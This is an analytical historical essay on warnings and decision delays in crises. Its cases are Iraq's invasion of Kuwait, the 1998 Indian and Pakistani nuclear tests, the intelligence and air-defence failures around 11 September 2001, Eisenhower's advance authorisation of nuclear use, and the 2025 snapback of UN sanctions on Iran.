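Once an invasion begins, the attacker's intentions are no longer in doubt. In the calculation used for Syria's reactor, the probability *p* rises to 1, and *C*, the harm of acting on a mistaken warning, drops out. A government no longer has to fear that its own measures will provoke the war or make it look like the aggressor. Hesitant allies change their minds for the same reasons, as King Fahd and the German government did within days. But the benefit of acting, *B*, is smaller too, because the response can no longer prevent the invasion, and freeing Kuwait took a war that ended in February 1991.

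The act has to be unmistakable for this to happen. On 19 January 2022 Biden said that if Russia made only a "minor incursion", the allies might end up arguing about what to do. The White House quickly corrected him, but he was probably right. Russia had taken Crimea in 2014 with soldiers in unmarked uniforms, and the Western response was slower and much milder than in 2022. Many analysts expected Saddam to seize only the disputed oil field and two islands. If he had, Fahd might have kept American troops out, and Bush would have had a much harder time winning support for an embargo.

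## India's and Pakistan's nuclear tests, May 1998

India conducted its first nuclear tests since 1974 on 11 May 1998, exploding three devices under the desert at Pokhran, and exploded two more on 13 May. American intelligence gave no warning of the tests, although it had followed the Iraqi army to the Kuwaiti border eight years earlier. Pakistan responded with its own tests on 28 May. This time the Americans watched the preparations and knew almost to the day when the site would be ready. In the seventeen days between India's first tests and Pakistan's, President Bill Clinton tried and failed to persuade Pakistan's leaders not to test.

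### A promise in a manifesto

The Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) fought the Indian elections of early 1998 on a manifesto that promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". It formed a government in March under Atal Behari Vajpayee. A CIA paper of 13 April on the new government's prospects hardly discussed nuclear weapons and suggested that no change of policy was imminent (Richelson, *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, 2006).

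Indian officials encouraged this view. Best (1998) reports in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* that on 14 April they told Bill Richardson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, that they were reviewing the country's whole security policy and that hasty action was unlikely. Samuel Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, later heard much the same in Washington. Some of the officials may have believed what they said, because Vajpayee had told very few people about the plan to test.

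Pakistan was less trusting. In April, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif wrote to the leaders of the major powers that he feared an Indian test. Rizvi (2001), in *Pakistan's Nuclear Testing*, writes that Pakistani leaders also raised the matter with American visitors that month. The Americans, who had also been to New Delhi, replied that India had no intention of testing. Pakistan had given such warnings for years, so this one was easy to dismiss.

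### What India had learned about satellites

In late 1995 American satellites photographed signs of test preparations at Pokhran. Analysts found the pictures "as clear as mud", according to documents edited by Burr (2013). The American ambassador, Frank Wisner, still organised a campaign to dissuade the Indian government, and India did not test.

The protest, together with press reports, also gave India an idea of what the satellites could see. In 1998 the Indians used camouflage netting and avoided communicating about the test, according to Karl Inderfurth, then the State Department's senior official for South Asia, in an interview published by ADST, an oral-history archive for American diplomats. Acting on the 1995 warning therefore made the next one harder to get. It was probably still worth doing, because it delayed India's tests by more than two years.

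Work that could have been preparation for a test had gone on at Pokhran through much of the 1990s, so analysts had to notice that the activity in the last few days before the tests was unusual. US agencies checked the site regularly but not constantly. According to EurAsian Times, a satellite recorded evidence of the preparations six hours before the explosions, but the analysts saw the pictures only when they arrived at work on the morning of 11 May.

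By then India had already tested. Inderfurth learned of it during his morning staff meeting, when an assistant brought in a CNN report. Vajpayee announced the tests himself, so nobody had to search the air for radioactive dust, as after the Soviet test in 1949. An analyst on night duty might have given the White House a few hours' warning, but would have had to persuade several sceptical superiors in that time.

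### The Jeremiah review

George Tenet, the CIA's director, admitted the failure in a press statement (1998): "We did not get it right. Period." He had given David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, ten days to find out why. Jeremiah's report is secret, but he described its findings at a news conference on 2 June, and the CIA (1998) published the transcript.

Jeremiah blamed a "mindset" that policymakers shared with the intelligence services. Both had assumed that the BJP would drop the risky parts of its manifesto once in office, as they thought Western politicians did. They also could not see why a government would give up economic benefits in order to test. Jeremiah thought the BJP had a reason to hurry, because its previous government had lasted 13 days and it now depended on a coalition of 14 parties.

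Jeremiah's team put ten analysts to work for five days on everything the agencies had collected about the test areas. They could piece together signs that something might be happening. Their task was easier than the original one because they knew that a test had taken place and when. But before the tests, only one analyst had been regularly assigned to the job. The United States was taking far more pictures than its staff could examine, and Jeremiah said that much of the material ended up "on the cutting room floor".

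When a reporter asked how much of the surprise was due to American failure and how much to Indian success, he answered, "About equal." He did not believe published reports that India had used preparations for missile tests as a diversion.

Jeremiah wanted the agencies to bring in outside experts whenever a country went through a major change, such as the BJP's election, and to have some analysts argue against the prevailing view. He also recommended more training and better tools for imagery analysts, and a manager with authority over all the agencies' intelligence collection. He said the agencies should divide their attention more evenly between weapons programmes in countries such as India and those in "rogue states".

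Most of these problems had occurred before. The agencies had also missed India's 1974 test, and Richelson notes that the inquiry then blamed low priority and poor communication between agencies. Best adds that Congress created new management posts in 1996 to improve coordination, but the most senior one stayed empty until May 1998.

Jeremiah doubted that a warning would have stopped the tests. The events of 1995 suggest that one might have, but the Indian government then had not promised voters a nuclear arsenal. Inderfurth called the surprise a policy failure as well. American officials could have read the manifesto and told Vajpayee directly what consequences a test would bring, without waiting for a photograph.

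### Pakistan's seventeen days

Pakistan had been able to test a nuclear device since the mid-1980s. It had already dug a tunnel under a mountain in Baluchistan, in the south-west, and practised with "cold tests", which set off a bomb's ordinary explosives without a nuclear explosion. *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Sublette, 2001) quotes at length from the most detailed account of the preparations, by a Pakistani writer named Azam. Azam's dates for the political decisions differ from those of other writers.

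| Date in May | Leaders in Islamabad | Test site | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | They ask scientists how ready Pakistan is | Scientists are told to begin preparations | |
| 13 | The cabinet's defence committee meets | | Clinton telephones Sharif and imposes sanctions on India |
| 15 | The committee meets again, according to Azam | Satellites detect equipment arriving at about this time | Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, visits Islamabad |
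| 18 | Sharif orders the explosion, according to Azam | | |
| 19 | | Teams of engineers fly to Baluchistan | |
| 21 | Newspaper editors urge Sharif to test | | Clinton asks Russia to restrain India |
| 25 | Sharif and the army chief decide to test, according to Rizvi | Soldiers start sealing the tunnel | |
| 27 | Sharif hears reports of a possible Indian attack | The site is ready | Clinton telephones again, and officials hand over a written offer |
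| 28 | Sharif gives the final signal | The devices explode at 3:16 p.m. | |

Accounts differ on when Pakistan's defence committee first met. Ali Sarwar Naqvi, who was in Pakistan's Foreign Office, recalls in an article for CISS, an Islamabad research centre, that the committee met on 13 May and could not agree. The Government of Pakistan (1998) confirmed in a statement that the committee met that day. Azam describes an inconclusive meeting on 15 May and does not mention an earlier one. The committee may have met twice, or Azam may have the date wrong.

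At the meeting Azam describes, the finance minister, Sartaj Aziz, was the only person who opposed testing. Pakistan had large debts and little more than a billion dollars in foreign reserves, so sanctions would hurt it more than they would hurt India. The foreign minister, Gohar Ayub Khan, wanted to test. Sharif did not commit himself.

Two Pakistani organisations, the Atomic Energy Commission and the laboratory run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, competed to carry out the test, and each said it could be ready in ten days. The commission had built the tunnel and got the job. Khan complained to the army chief, General Jehangir Karamat, and Sharif let some of Khan's staff take part. The quarrel does not seem to have delayed the work.

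Accounts of the army's role also conflict. Sublette writes that the generals had wanted to test for years and would probably have overthrown Sharif if he had refused. Thomas Simons, the American ambassador, told ADST that the army was not pushing for a test and left the decision to the prime minister. Simons heard this partly from Karamat, who had reason to present the army as obedient. Rizvi thinks the senior officers favoured testing, but he too reports that Karamat promised to support whatever Sharif decided. Sharif's fear of losing office seems to have come at least as much from politicians and newspapers as from the army.

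That pressure grew after about 20 May. Indian ministers were making threatening speeches about Kashmir, which both countries claim, and Indian and Pakistani troops were exchanging fire there more often. At a meeting with Sharif on the 21st, according to Simons, a newspaper owner shouted, "If you don't explode, we're going to explode you." One Islamic party threatened street protests if Pakistan did not test by the 30th. Benazir Bhutto, the opposition leader, publicly demanded a test, although American cables described by Imtiaz (2011) show that she privately accepted its effects would be disastrous.

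### When Sharif decided

Azam believes that a smaller group of ministers and commanders made the decision at a secret meeting on 16 or 17 May. He has no record of this meeting but infers it because nobody else had the authority. He reports that on the 18th Sharif told the head of the Atomic Energy Commission to "conduct the explosion". The foreign minister's public statements support the earlier date. Over the weekend of 16–17 May, The Independent quoted him as saying that the cabinet had already decided and that it was only "a question of timing".

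Rizvi instead writes that the government shifted clearly towards testing on 20 May and that the decision came at a meeting between Sharif and Karamat on 25 May. Naqvi also remembers the government weighing its options until then.

These accounts are easier to reconcile if the order of 18 May was mainly an order to get ready. The engineers needed ten days to prepare a test, so Sharif had to start their work before he decided whether to go ahead. He could still have cancelled the test on the 27th. The 25th is therefore the better date for the decision, though by then it would have been embarrassing to turn back.

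Reports of an imminent Indian air strike came too late to have caused that decision. Naqvi dates the alarm to the night of 26 May and Rizvi to the night after. India denied any such plan, and no independent source confirmed one. Some Pakistanis suspected the military of using the story to stop Sharif from changing his mind.

### Days for deciding and days for digging

Straight after India's tests, Pakistan's Foreign Office asked the Atomic Energy Commission how soon it could respond. Naqvi remembers the answer as about two weeks, and writes that this "gave us time to ponder". Much of the time between the two countries' tests was therefore unavoidable, however quickly the politicians decided.

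The engineers who flew out on 19 May spent about five days assembling the devices, laying cables and rehearsing the firing by remote control. Soldiers then sealed the tunnel with 6,000 bags of cement. They finished on the afternoon of 26 May, and the cement needed another 24 hours to set.

If Sharif had given a firm order on 11 May, Pakistan could have tested on the 21st with ten days of preparation, or on the 25th with two weeks. It tested on the 28th, so indecision added three to seven days to the ten to fourteen that the engineers needed anyway. The lower figure is more likely, because Sublette doubts that anyone could have organised such a complicated test in ten days. American satellites had also detected equipment arriving before the order of 18 May, so the engineers were already using some of the time that the ministers spent arguing.

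In most of the earlier cases, governments began preparing to act only after they had decided to do so. Pakistan began preparing its tests before deciding whether to hold them and kept working during the debate, so two weeks of debate delayed the tests by only a few days.

### Why the American offers failed

Washington had the same two weeks to change Sharif's mind. Talbott arrived on 15 May with offers of economic and military aid and an invitation for Sharif to visit Washington. The Diplomat's *Behind the Scenes of US Nuclear Diplomacy With India* (2024) draws on Talbott's papers, in which Sharif admits that pressure to test is "mounting by the hour" but says he has not decided. According to Radio Pakistan's *Home Broadcasts* (1998), Sharif also told Talbott that Pakistan would wait to see whether the sanctions against India lasted.

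The United States imposed sanctions on India after its tests, but other major powers seemed unlikely to follow. The leaders of the G8, a group of major powers, only criticized India when they met in England the weekend after the tests, and Russia opposed sanctions of any kind. Rizvi writes that within a week of India's tests, Pakistani officials had concluded that India would escape serious punishment. This weakened the case against a Pakistani test, because Pakistan could hope to escape serious punishment too.

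The American offers were also vague. They included 28 F-16 fighters that Pakistan had already paid for but the United States had refused to deliver. Clinton's officials promised to seek repeal of the Pressler Amendment, which had stopped most American aid and arms sales to Pakistan since 1990, but only Congress could repeal it. Pakistan wanted some debt relief and, above all, a guarantee of protection against a nuclear-armed India. Neither the United States nor China would give that guarantee. Rizvi quotes the South Asia scholar Stephen Cohen, who pointed out that North Korea had received $4 billion in American assistance to cap its nuclear programme.

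For more than a week Clinton had reason to think that persuasion was working. On 21 May he told President Boris Yeltsin of Russia that his efforts to restrain Pakistan "so far have been successful", according to the White House's *Telephone Conversation with Russian President Boris Yeltsin* (1998). He was worried about India's threats over Kashmir and asked Yeltsin to speak to Vajpayee. But Pakistan's engineers had been at the test site for only two days, and Pakistan could not yet have tested even if Sharif had wanted to. Until the tunnel was ready, Sharif could listen to offers without delaying a test, so the absence of one was weak evidence of restraint.

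Simons recalled that the Americans knew "kind of to the day" how long the preparations would take. Yet Talbott's colleagues did not hand over a detailed written package until the night of 27 May, twelve days after his visit. Clinton made a last, 25-minute call to Sharif that night, his fourth since India's tests by Rizvi's count and his fifth by Inderfurth's. The next morning Simons took a copy of the package to the prime minister's residence and waited outside while the leaders met. Karamat later told Simons that he had described the assurances to Sharif as "very, very substantial".

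An offer on those terms would have had a better chance before 20 May. Sharif was reluctant to test and told the Americans he wished he could drop the bombs into the Arabian Sea. A Gallup poll published on 25 May found that 30 per cent of Pakistanis favoured restraint, rising to 48 per cent if Pakistan received incentives such as debt relief. In another poll, only 23 per cent would accept American aid in return for giving up the nuclear programme, though that was a much larger concession than not testing.

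Even a prompt offer would probably have failed without a security guarantee. More aid could have made sanctions easier to avoid, but it would not have countered India's threats or protected Sharif from opponents who called restraint a surrender. Simons thought Sharif was probably right that he would lose office if he did not test.

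## September 11, 2001: a known danger without a date or place

In the summer of 2001 many American officials were sure that al-Qaeda was planning a major attack, but they did not know when, where or how. Their information was less precise than in May 1998, when officials knew almost to the day how soon Pakistan could test a nuclear device. Al-Qaeda was an Islamist terrorist network that Osama bin Laden ran from Afghanistan under the protection of the ruling Taliban. Nineteen of its members seized four airliners on 11 September. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died.

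In 2001, senior officials were slowly reviewing policy on al-Qaeda while the intelligence agencies were separately warning of an attack within days or weeks.

| Date in 2001 | Policy | Warnings | Days left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January | The White House's counterterrorism chief asks for a cabinet-level meeting | | 229 |
| 7 March | Deputies meet informally | | 188 |
| 30 April | Deputies order wider reviews | | 134 |
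| 7 June | A draft directive circulates | | 96 |
| 28 June | | Analysts expect a major attack in July | 75 |
| 5 July | | Domestic agencies receive a briefing | 68 |
| 27 July | | The surge in reports has stopped | 46 |
| 6 August | | The president reads about a possible attack at home | 36 |
| 15 August | | The FBI begins investigating a student pilot | 27 |
| 28 August | | The FBI asks its New York office to find a suspect | 14 |
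| 4 September | The cabinet-level meeting takes place | | 7 |

### 222 days to a meeting

Richard Clarke coordinated counterterrorism for President Clinton and kept the job under President George W. Bush. Five days after Bush took office, Clarke sent a memo to Condoleezza Rice, the new national security adviser. In the memo, published in *Bush Administration's First Memo on al-Qaeda Declassified* (Elias, 2005), he asked "urgently" for a meeting of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group on national security. He wanted decisions on secret aid to the Northern Alliance, the Taliban's armed opponents, and on a response to the bombing of the destroyer USS Cole, which had killed 17 sailors in October 2000. The principals met 222 days after Clarke sent the memo.

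Rice wanted the proposals to go first to the Deputies Committee, a group of second-ranking officials. According to the 9/11 Commission, the bipartisan panel that investigated the attacks, the deputies treated al-Qaeda as part of a larger problem that included Afghanistan and Pakistan, and reviewed policy on both countries. Clarke objected that the principals had already discussed Iraq and Sudan without such a review.

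The reviews produced a draft directive to "eliminate" al-Qaeda, with a larger programme of covert action. Rice saw it as a comprehensive new strategy, but Clarke thought it was much the same as the plan he had sent her in January. He testified that the issue was ready for the principals in July, but their calendar was full and many were on holiday in August. They approved the directive on 4 September with little discussion. By 11 September it still had no funding and Bush had not signed it. Rice told the 9/11 Commission in 2004 that the administration had kept existing operations against al-Qaeda going in the meantime.

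The wait also weakened the case for responding to the Cole attack. In January the CIA gave Bush only a "preliminary judgment" that al-Qaeda was responsible, with no proof that bin Laden had ordered the bombing. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, came to think that too much time had passed, and his deputy called the attack "stale".

A shorter review would probably not have prevented the September attacks. A member of the commission asked Clarke whether there was "the remotest chance" that adopting his proposals in January would have prevented them, and he answered no. His plan was meant to weaken al-Qaeda over three to five years. Officials spent the summer arguing over who would pay for an armed drone to hunt bin Laden and who would give the order to fire. The commission found that these disputes made little difference because engineers were still fixing the drone's missile.

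### A summer of warnings

In July 1995, six years before September 11, a national intelligence estimate predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States and named the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation as vulnerable. The agencies issued a short update in 1997 but produced no further estimate on terrorism before September 11.

Bush received more than 40 briefing articles related to bin Laden between 20 January and 10 September 2001. On the 25th anniversary of the attacks, the CIA declassified dozens of reports it had given to Clinton and Bush. *CIA declassifies dozens of never-before-seen intelligence reports related to 9/11* (CBS News, 2026) counts 71 of them, and *Before 9/11, the warnings were there* (Edelson, 2026) counts 69. One report warned that al-Qaeda might fly a plane full of explosives into an American city. This appears to be a 1998 warning that the 9/11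 Commission had already described and that nobody could corroborate.

*The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, traces the warnings through the summer. On 28 June Clarke told Rice that analysts at four agencies agreed with him that a major attack was likely in July. This is the best date for when the threat was recognized. But the intelligence reports contained few details of time, place, method or target, and most pointed to attacks overseas.

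American officials abroad responded quickly. In late June, Central Command put troops in six countries on the highest alert, the Fifth Fleet left port in Bahrain, and the embassy in Yemen closed. Operations against al-Qaeda cells involved 20 countries and may have prevented some attacks.

In mid-July new reports indicated that bin Laden had postponed his plans, perhaps by two months. On 27 July Clarke told Rice that the surge in warnings had stopped, but he urged her to keep readiness high. Grabo had described the same kind of lull before conventional attacks. The commission could not establish whether the summer's reports were about the September plot.

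### Why the alert did not reach the home agencies

On 5 July Clarke's group briefed officials from the FBI, the immigration service, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and other domestic agencies. Those present remembered being told not to pass the information on, which they took to mean they could not send warnings to their field offices. The immigration service's representative asked for a summary she could share but never received one. Nobody asked the agencies what they planned to do.

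Embassies and military commands had practised responses to terrorist threats, but the domestic agencies had no plan and nobody told them to write one. Rice believed the FBI had ordered its 56 field offices to watch suspects more closely, but the FBI could later find only a message of 13 April, which did not mention a threat inside the United States. John Ashcroft, the attorney general, assumed the FBI was doing what was necessary and did not ask. The FAA held 27 special security briefings for airlines between May and the attacks, but none covered suicide hijackings.

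The commission attributes the failure to a gap between two groups of agencies. The CIA was watching for attacks on Americans abroad, while the FBI was waiting for evidence of terrorists already living in the country. Neither was looking for foreigners who would enter the United States to attack it. Few people were working on the problem. The FBI's head of counterterrorism said he wished he'd had 500 analysts studying the threat reports instead of two. The CIA's new branch for long-range analysis of terrorism did not get a chief until 10 September.

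The same agencies had mobilised eighteen months earlier. In December 1999 a customs officer caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives across the Canadian border, apparently to bomb Los Angeles airport. The arrest was on front pages, and local police and airport managers received intelligence they had never seen before. In 2001 almost all the warnings were secret, and no comparable arrest was in the news.

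### Three leads

In July an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote to headquarters that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. He asked for a list of the schools and for permission to check visa records. Nobody acted on the memo, and the managers he had addressed it to did not see it until after the attacks.

On 15 August the FBI's Minneapolis office opened an investigation of Zacarias Moussaoui, who knew little about flying but was paying to learn on a Boeing 747 simulator. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa. The agents had to link him to a foreign power to get an intelligence warrant to search his laptop. France connected him to a rebel leader in Chechnya, but FBI headquarters decided this was not enough. The FBI asked Britain for information on 21 August. The British did not treat the request as urgent until 11 September, and two days later they learned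 that Moussaoui had attended an al-Qaeda camp. The commission thought this information would have resolved the warrant dispute if it had arrived in August.

George Tenet, the CIA's director, heard about Moussaoui on 23 August in a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He regarded the matter as an FBI case and did not raise it with the White House. The FBI's acting director did not hear of the case until 11 September.

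The government took longest to act on a lead about two of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi. The CIA had tracked them to a meeting in Malaysia in January 2000 and knew that Mihdhar had an American visa. In March 2000 it received a cable reporting that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but nobody acted on it. On 24 July 2001 an FBI analyst working at the CIA began rereading the files, which a colleague had asked her to do in her free time.

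She found the cable on 21 August. The next day she learned that Mihdhar had re-entered the country on 4 July, and by the 24th both men were on a watchlist. On the 28th the FBI sent its New York office a request marked "Routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond. The job went to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. More experienced agents could not help because an analyst at headquarters misunderstood the rules on sharing intelligence with criminal investigators. The agent asked the FBI's Los Angeles office for help on 11 September.

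No one understood the cable for seventeen months, which left only three weeks before the attacks. Both men had used their real names in the United States, so a faster search might have found them, though the commission thought this would still have taken luck.

### The morning of the attacks

On 11 September, officials had to make decisions in minutes that would normally take days. The FAA's controllers could see that airliners were in trouble, but only the military had fighters. The table uses times from the 9/11 Commission. The air defence it refers to is the north-eastern sector of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that guards North American airspace.

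| Flight | Controllers suspect a hijacking | Air defence hears | Crash | Notice of the hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:25 | 8:38 | 8:46 | 9 minutes |
| United 175 | 8:53 | 9:03 | 9:03 | None |
| American 77 | 9:21 | 9:34, only that it is missing | 9:37 | None |
| United 93 | 9:32 | 10:07 | 10:03 | None |

Under the official procedure, reports of a hijacking had to pass up through the FAA to its headquarters, then to the Pentagon's command centre and the defence secretary's office, before orders went down to NORAD. The planners had assumed that the pilot would report the hijacking, that there would be plenty of time, and that fighters would only follow the plane. The air defence sector had notice of American 11 only because controllers in Boston ignored the procedure and telephoned it directly. General Larry Arnold, who commanded NORAD's forces in the continental United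 States, told the sector to launch fighters and "get authorities later". The fighters took off at 8:53, after American 11 had hit the first tower.

FAA headquarters knew by 9:34 that United 93 had been hijacked, 29 minutes before it crashed. At 9:36 controllers in Cleveland asked the FAA's command centre whether anyone had requested fighters, and were told that more senior people had to decide. At 9:49 the command centre asked headquarters about requesting fighters and was told, "Oh, God, I don't know," and headquarters never made the request.

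At 9:21 the FAA told the sector that American 11 was still in the air and heading for Washington, although it had crashed 35 minutes earlier. The second pair of fighters took off from Langley, in Virginia, to intercept it, but flew out over the ocean because of a misleading flight plan. They were about 150 miles away when American 77 hit the Pentagon.

NORAD officials testified in 2003 that they had heard about United 93 at 9:16. The hijackers did not attack its crew until 9:28, and tapes and logs from the day showed that the officials were wrong.

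### The order to shoot down airliners

Before 2001, officials understood that only the president or the defense secretary could order pilots to shoot down an airliner. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004) describes an exercise Clarke ran in 1998, in which terrorists flew a stolen jet full of explosives towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could launch fighters but had no way to get the president's instructions to the pilots, and the exercise did not resolve this problem.

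Vice President Dick Cheney reached the conference room of the White House shelter shortly before 10:00. He and Bush both remembered a telephone call soon afterwards in which Bush authorised a shoot-down, but people taking notes nearby did not record such a call. The government did not release the notes of the commission's interview with the two men until November 2022 (Han, 2022, *9/11 Commission's 2004 Interview of Bush and Cheney Declassified*).

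Between 10:10 and 10:15 a military aide told Cheney that a hijacked plane was 80 miles away, and Cheney gave the order to engage it. The plane was United 93, which had already crashed. The Secret Service was probably relying on the plane's projected path.

Cheney decided within seconds, but the shoot-down order took another 16 to 21 minutes to reach the air defence sector. It arrived in a chat message at 10:31, 28 minutes after United 93 crashed, and like Marshall's warning in 1941, it came too late to help. The sector's officers did not pass it on because they were unsure how the pilots should act on it. At about 10:10, they had told the Langley pilots that they had no clearance to shoot.

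The 9/11 Commission's *Memorandum for the Record*, an early staff paper, gives different times. It puts Cheney's verbal authority at 10:12, but finds that NORAD's commander had clear authority of his own only by 10:46, after the Joint Chiefs had raised the military's alert level.

Meanwhile an Air National Guard general at Andrews, near Washington, had contacted the Secret Service after hearing second-hand that it wanted fighters in the air. An agent relayed an instruction to protect the White House and take out any aircraft that threatened the Capitol. From 10:42 the general's pilots took off with permission to decide whether to shoot. Two groups of fighters were now over the capital under different orders, and Bush and Cheney did not know about the group from Andrews. At 10:39 Cheney had told Rumsfeld that he understood pilots had already shot down "a couple of aircraft", but no pilot had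 fired at any.

NORAD officials maintained that they would have stopped United 93 from reaching Washington. The commission doubted this because it estimated that the plane would have arrived between 10:13 and 10:23, at least eight minutes before the air defense sector received the shoot-down order. The passengers responded sooner. They learned about the World Trade Center attacks by telephone, reportedly took a vote, and attacked the hijackers 29 minutes after the hijacking began.

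### Were the warnings specific enough?

The dispute centres on the CIA's *Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US* (2001), which Bush received on 6 August. It was the 36th briefing item that year on bin Laden or al-Qaeda and the first about an attack in the United States. Bush told the commission that the article was historical and that he would have acted if his advisers had told him of a cell in the country. Much of it concerned events between 1997 and 1999, but it also mentioned "patterns of suspicious activity in this country consistent with preparations for hijackings". Two of the analysts involved said they had wanted to show that the danger was current.

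Bush did not ask for a meeting about the briefing, and the commission found no sign that he and his advisers discussed the domestic threat again before the attacks. Ashcroft and Clarke did not receive the president's version. The next day, a wider group received a shorter version, the CIA's *Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in the US* (2001), which left out the reference to hijackings.

In Bush's defense, nobody had given him a date, a target or a name, and even Clarke testified that a warning of suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among many thousands of threat reports. The commission accepted that the reports were vague but argued that the agencies could have made them more specific. Analysts had long listed warning signs for other kinds of surprise attack, but nobody had done so for an attack with hijacked aircraft. Flight training by suspected extremists would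 have been an obvious sign, and both the Phoenix memo and Moussaoui's arrest would have matched it.

The commission has the better argument, because how much detail a leader needs depends on the response. Grounding flights for a day requires a date and arresting a hijacker requires a name, but telling FBI offices to report suspicious student pilots requires neither, and a false alarm would have done little harm. Airlines could hardly have fitted stronger cockpit doors to their fleets in the 36 days after the August briefing, but the FAA could have told crews within days that hijackers might intend to crash the plane. The passengers on United 93 fought back after they heard what had happened to the other planes, so knowing the method was useful even without a date or a target.

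## Plans and authority prepared in advance

On September 11, air defence officers received the shoot-down order after the last hijacked plane had crashed. A government can settle some questions before a crisis, such as what action to take, how much evidence to require and who can authorise it. This leaves less to do when a warning comes, but also fewer chances to notice that the warning is wrong.

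### Four devices and the stages they shorten

A prepared option, such as Schwarzkopf's war plan in 1990, is a response that officials have designed, and perhaps rehearsed, before a crisis. An agreed threshold is a rule, set in advance, for how much evidence is enough for a given step. In 1949, the US Air Force's threshold for an alert was 50 radioactive counts a minute on a filter paper. Pre-delegation authorizes a subordinate in advance to act under stated conditions without further approval. An automatic default is a measure that takes effect on a set date unless somebody stops it.

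| Device | Stage it shortens | Delay it removes | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared option | Choice, sometimes execution | Designing a response | Deciding whether to use it |
| Agreed threshold | Analysis and choice | Arguing over whether the evidence is enough | Checking that the evidence is genuine |
| Pre-delegation | Dissemination and choice | Reaching a leader and waiting for an answer | The subordinate's own decision |
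| Automatic default | Choice | Winning a new vote | The waiting period |

None of them shortens collection. A government with all four still has to detect the threat.

### Eisenhower's advance authorisations

In February 1955 a panel of scientists advised President Eisenhower to arm American air defences with nuclear warheads. They thought the time after radar detected Soviet bombers would be too short and hectic to get his permission, so they also recommended "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads" (National Security Archive, *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements*, 2010). A practice alert that June exposed another possible source of delay. The Department of Defense (1956) told Eisenhower that there could be serious delays in authorising the Atomic Energy Commission to hand over its weapons, even with no attack to disrupt officials'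 work.

Eisenhower signed the authorisation for air defence in April 1956. Instructions covering other kinds of attack, which were meant to save minutes, took more than three and a half years. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) dates his request for a policy to March 1956, his approval of guidelines to May 1957 and his approval of the final instructions to late 1959. Much of that time went on wording. Burr (2001) reports in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* that Eisenhower objected in 1958 that giving the authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and that he wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the text.

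The instructions went to the heads of a few major commands, including Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* limits the authority to cases too urgent for a presidential decision. Commanders had to make sure they did not assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", and it lapsed as soon as they could reach the president or his successor.

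The permitted response depended on where the Soviets attacked. If they struck the United States and nobody could reach the president, SAC's commander could retaliate against the Soviet Union. If they attacked only American forces abroad, commanders could use nuclear weapons against the attackers but not against Soviet territory, according to the National Security Archive. Burr points out that the attack on forces abroad could be conventional, such as an invasion that overwhelmed American troops in West Germany.

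With these instructions in place, the Soviets could not be sure that destroying Washington would prevent retaliation. But a commander might misjudge what was happening. McGeorge Bundy warned Kennedy in January 1961 that a subordinate who could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Robert McNamara worried two years later that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. Yet Kennedy left the instructions in force, and in March 1964 McNamara recommended an updated version that was "basically the same".

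Advance authority also influenced which weapons the forces had. During the Cuban missile crisis, the rules for air defence around Florida allowed only conventional warheads. General John Gerhart, the head of NORAD, reminded the Joint Chiefs that he already had authority to use nuclear warheads, and that most of his Nike-Hercules anti-aircraft missile units had nothing else. The chiefs kept the ban on nuclear warheads around Florida but said he could use them if events elsewhere pointed to a wider attack. Their staff then found that his claim about the units was largely true. The battalion on its way to Miami had conventional warheads, but commanders across most of the country had few to use if Washington wanted restraint.

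### Thirty days to restore sanctions

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions if Iran broke the agreement, so the negotiators created a "snapback" procedure that a veto could not block. Security Council Report (2025) explains that a party to the agreement could take a complaint of "significant non-performance" to a joint commission, which had up to 35 days to resolve it. The party could then notify the Security Council, and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. France, Britain or the United States could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing a resolution to continue the relief.

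| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since notification |
|---|---|---|
| 8 August | France, Germany and Britain write to the UN about the snapback | |
| 28 August | The three notify the Security Council | 0 |
| 19 September | A resolution to continue the relief fails | 22 |
| 26 September | The Council rejects a six-month delay | 29 |
| 27 September | The sanctions return at 8 p.m. | 30 |
| 18 October | The resolution that contains the snapback is due to end | 51 |

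The Europeans had little time to spare. If they had given notice after 18 September, the snapback would have expired before the 30 days were up.

The snapback saved time, and without it the sanctions would probably not have returned at all. Russia and China proposed the six-month delay, which the news agency Trend reports received four votes in favor, nine against and two abstentions. Nine votes are enough to pass a resolution if no permanent member vetoes it, so there may have been a majority for sanctions, but Russia and China would almost certainly have vetoed them.

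However, opponents could still reject the result of the default. Russia's ambassador argued that the Europeans had no right to use the mechanism because they had not met their own obligations, while Britain's ambassador called their decision "entirely legal", according to UN News (2025). Governments have to enforce sanctions themselves, so a government that considers the sanctions void can decline to enforce them. Axios' *UN Security Council moves to impose "snapback" sanctions on Iran* (2025) reported that Iran was expected to reduce its cooperation with nuclear inspectors.

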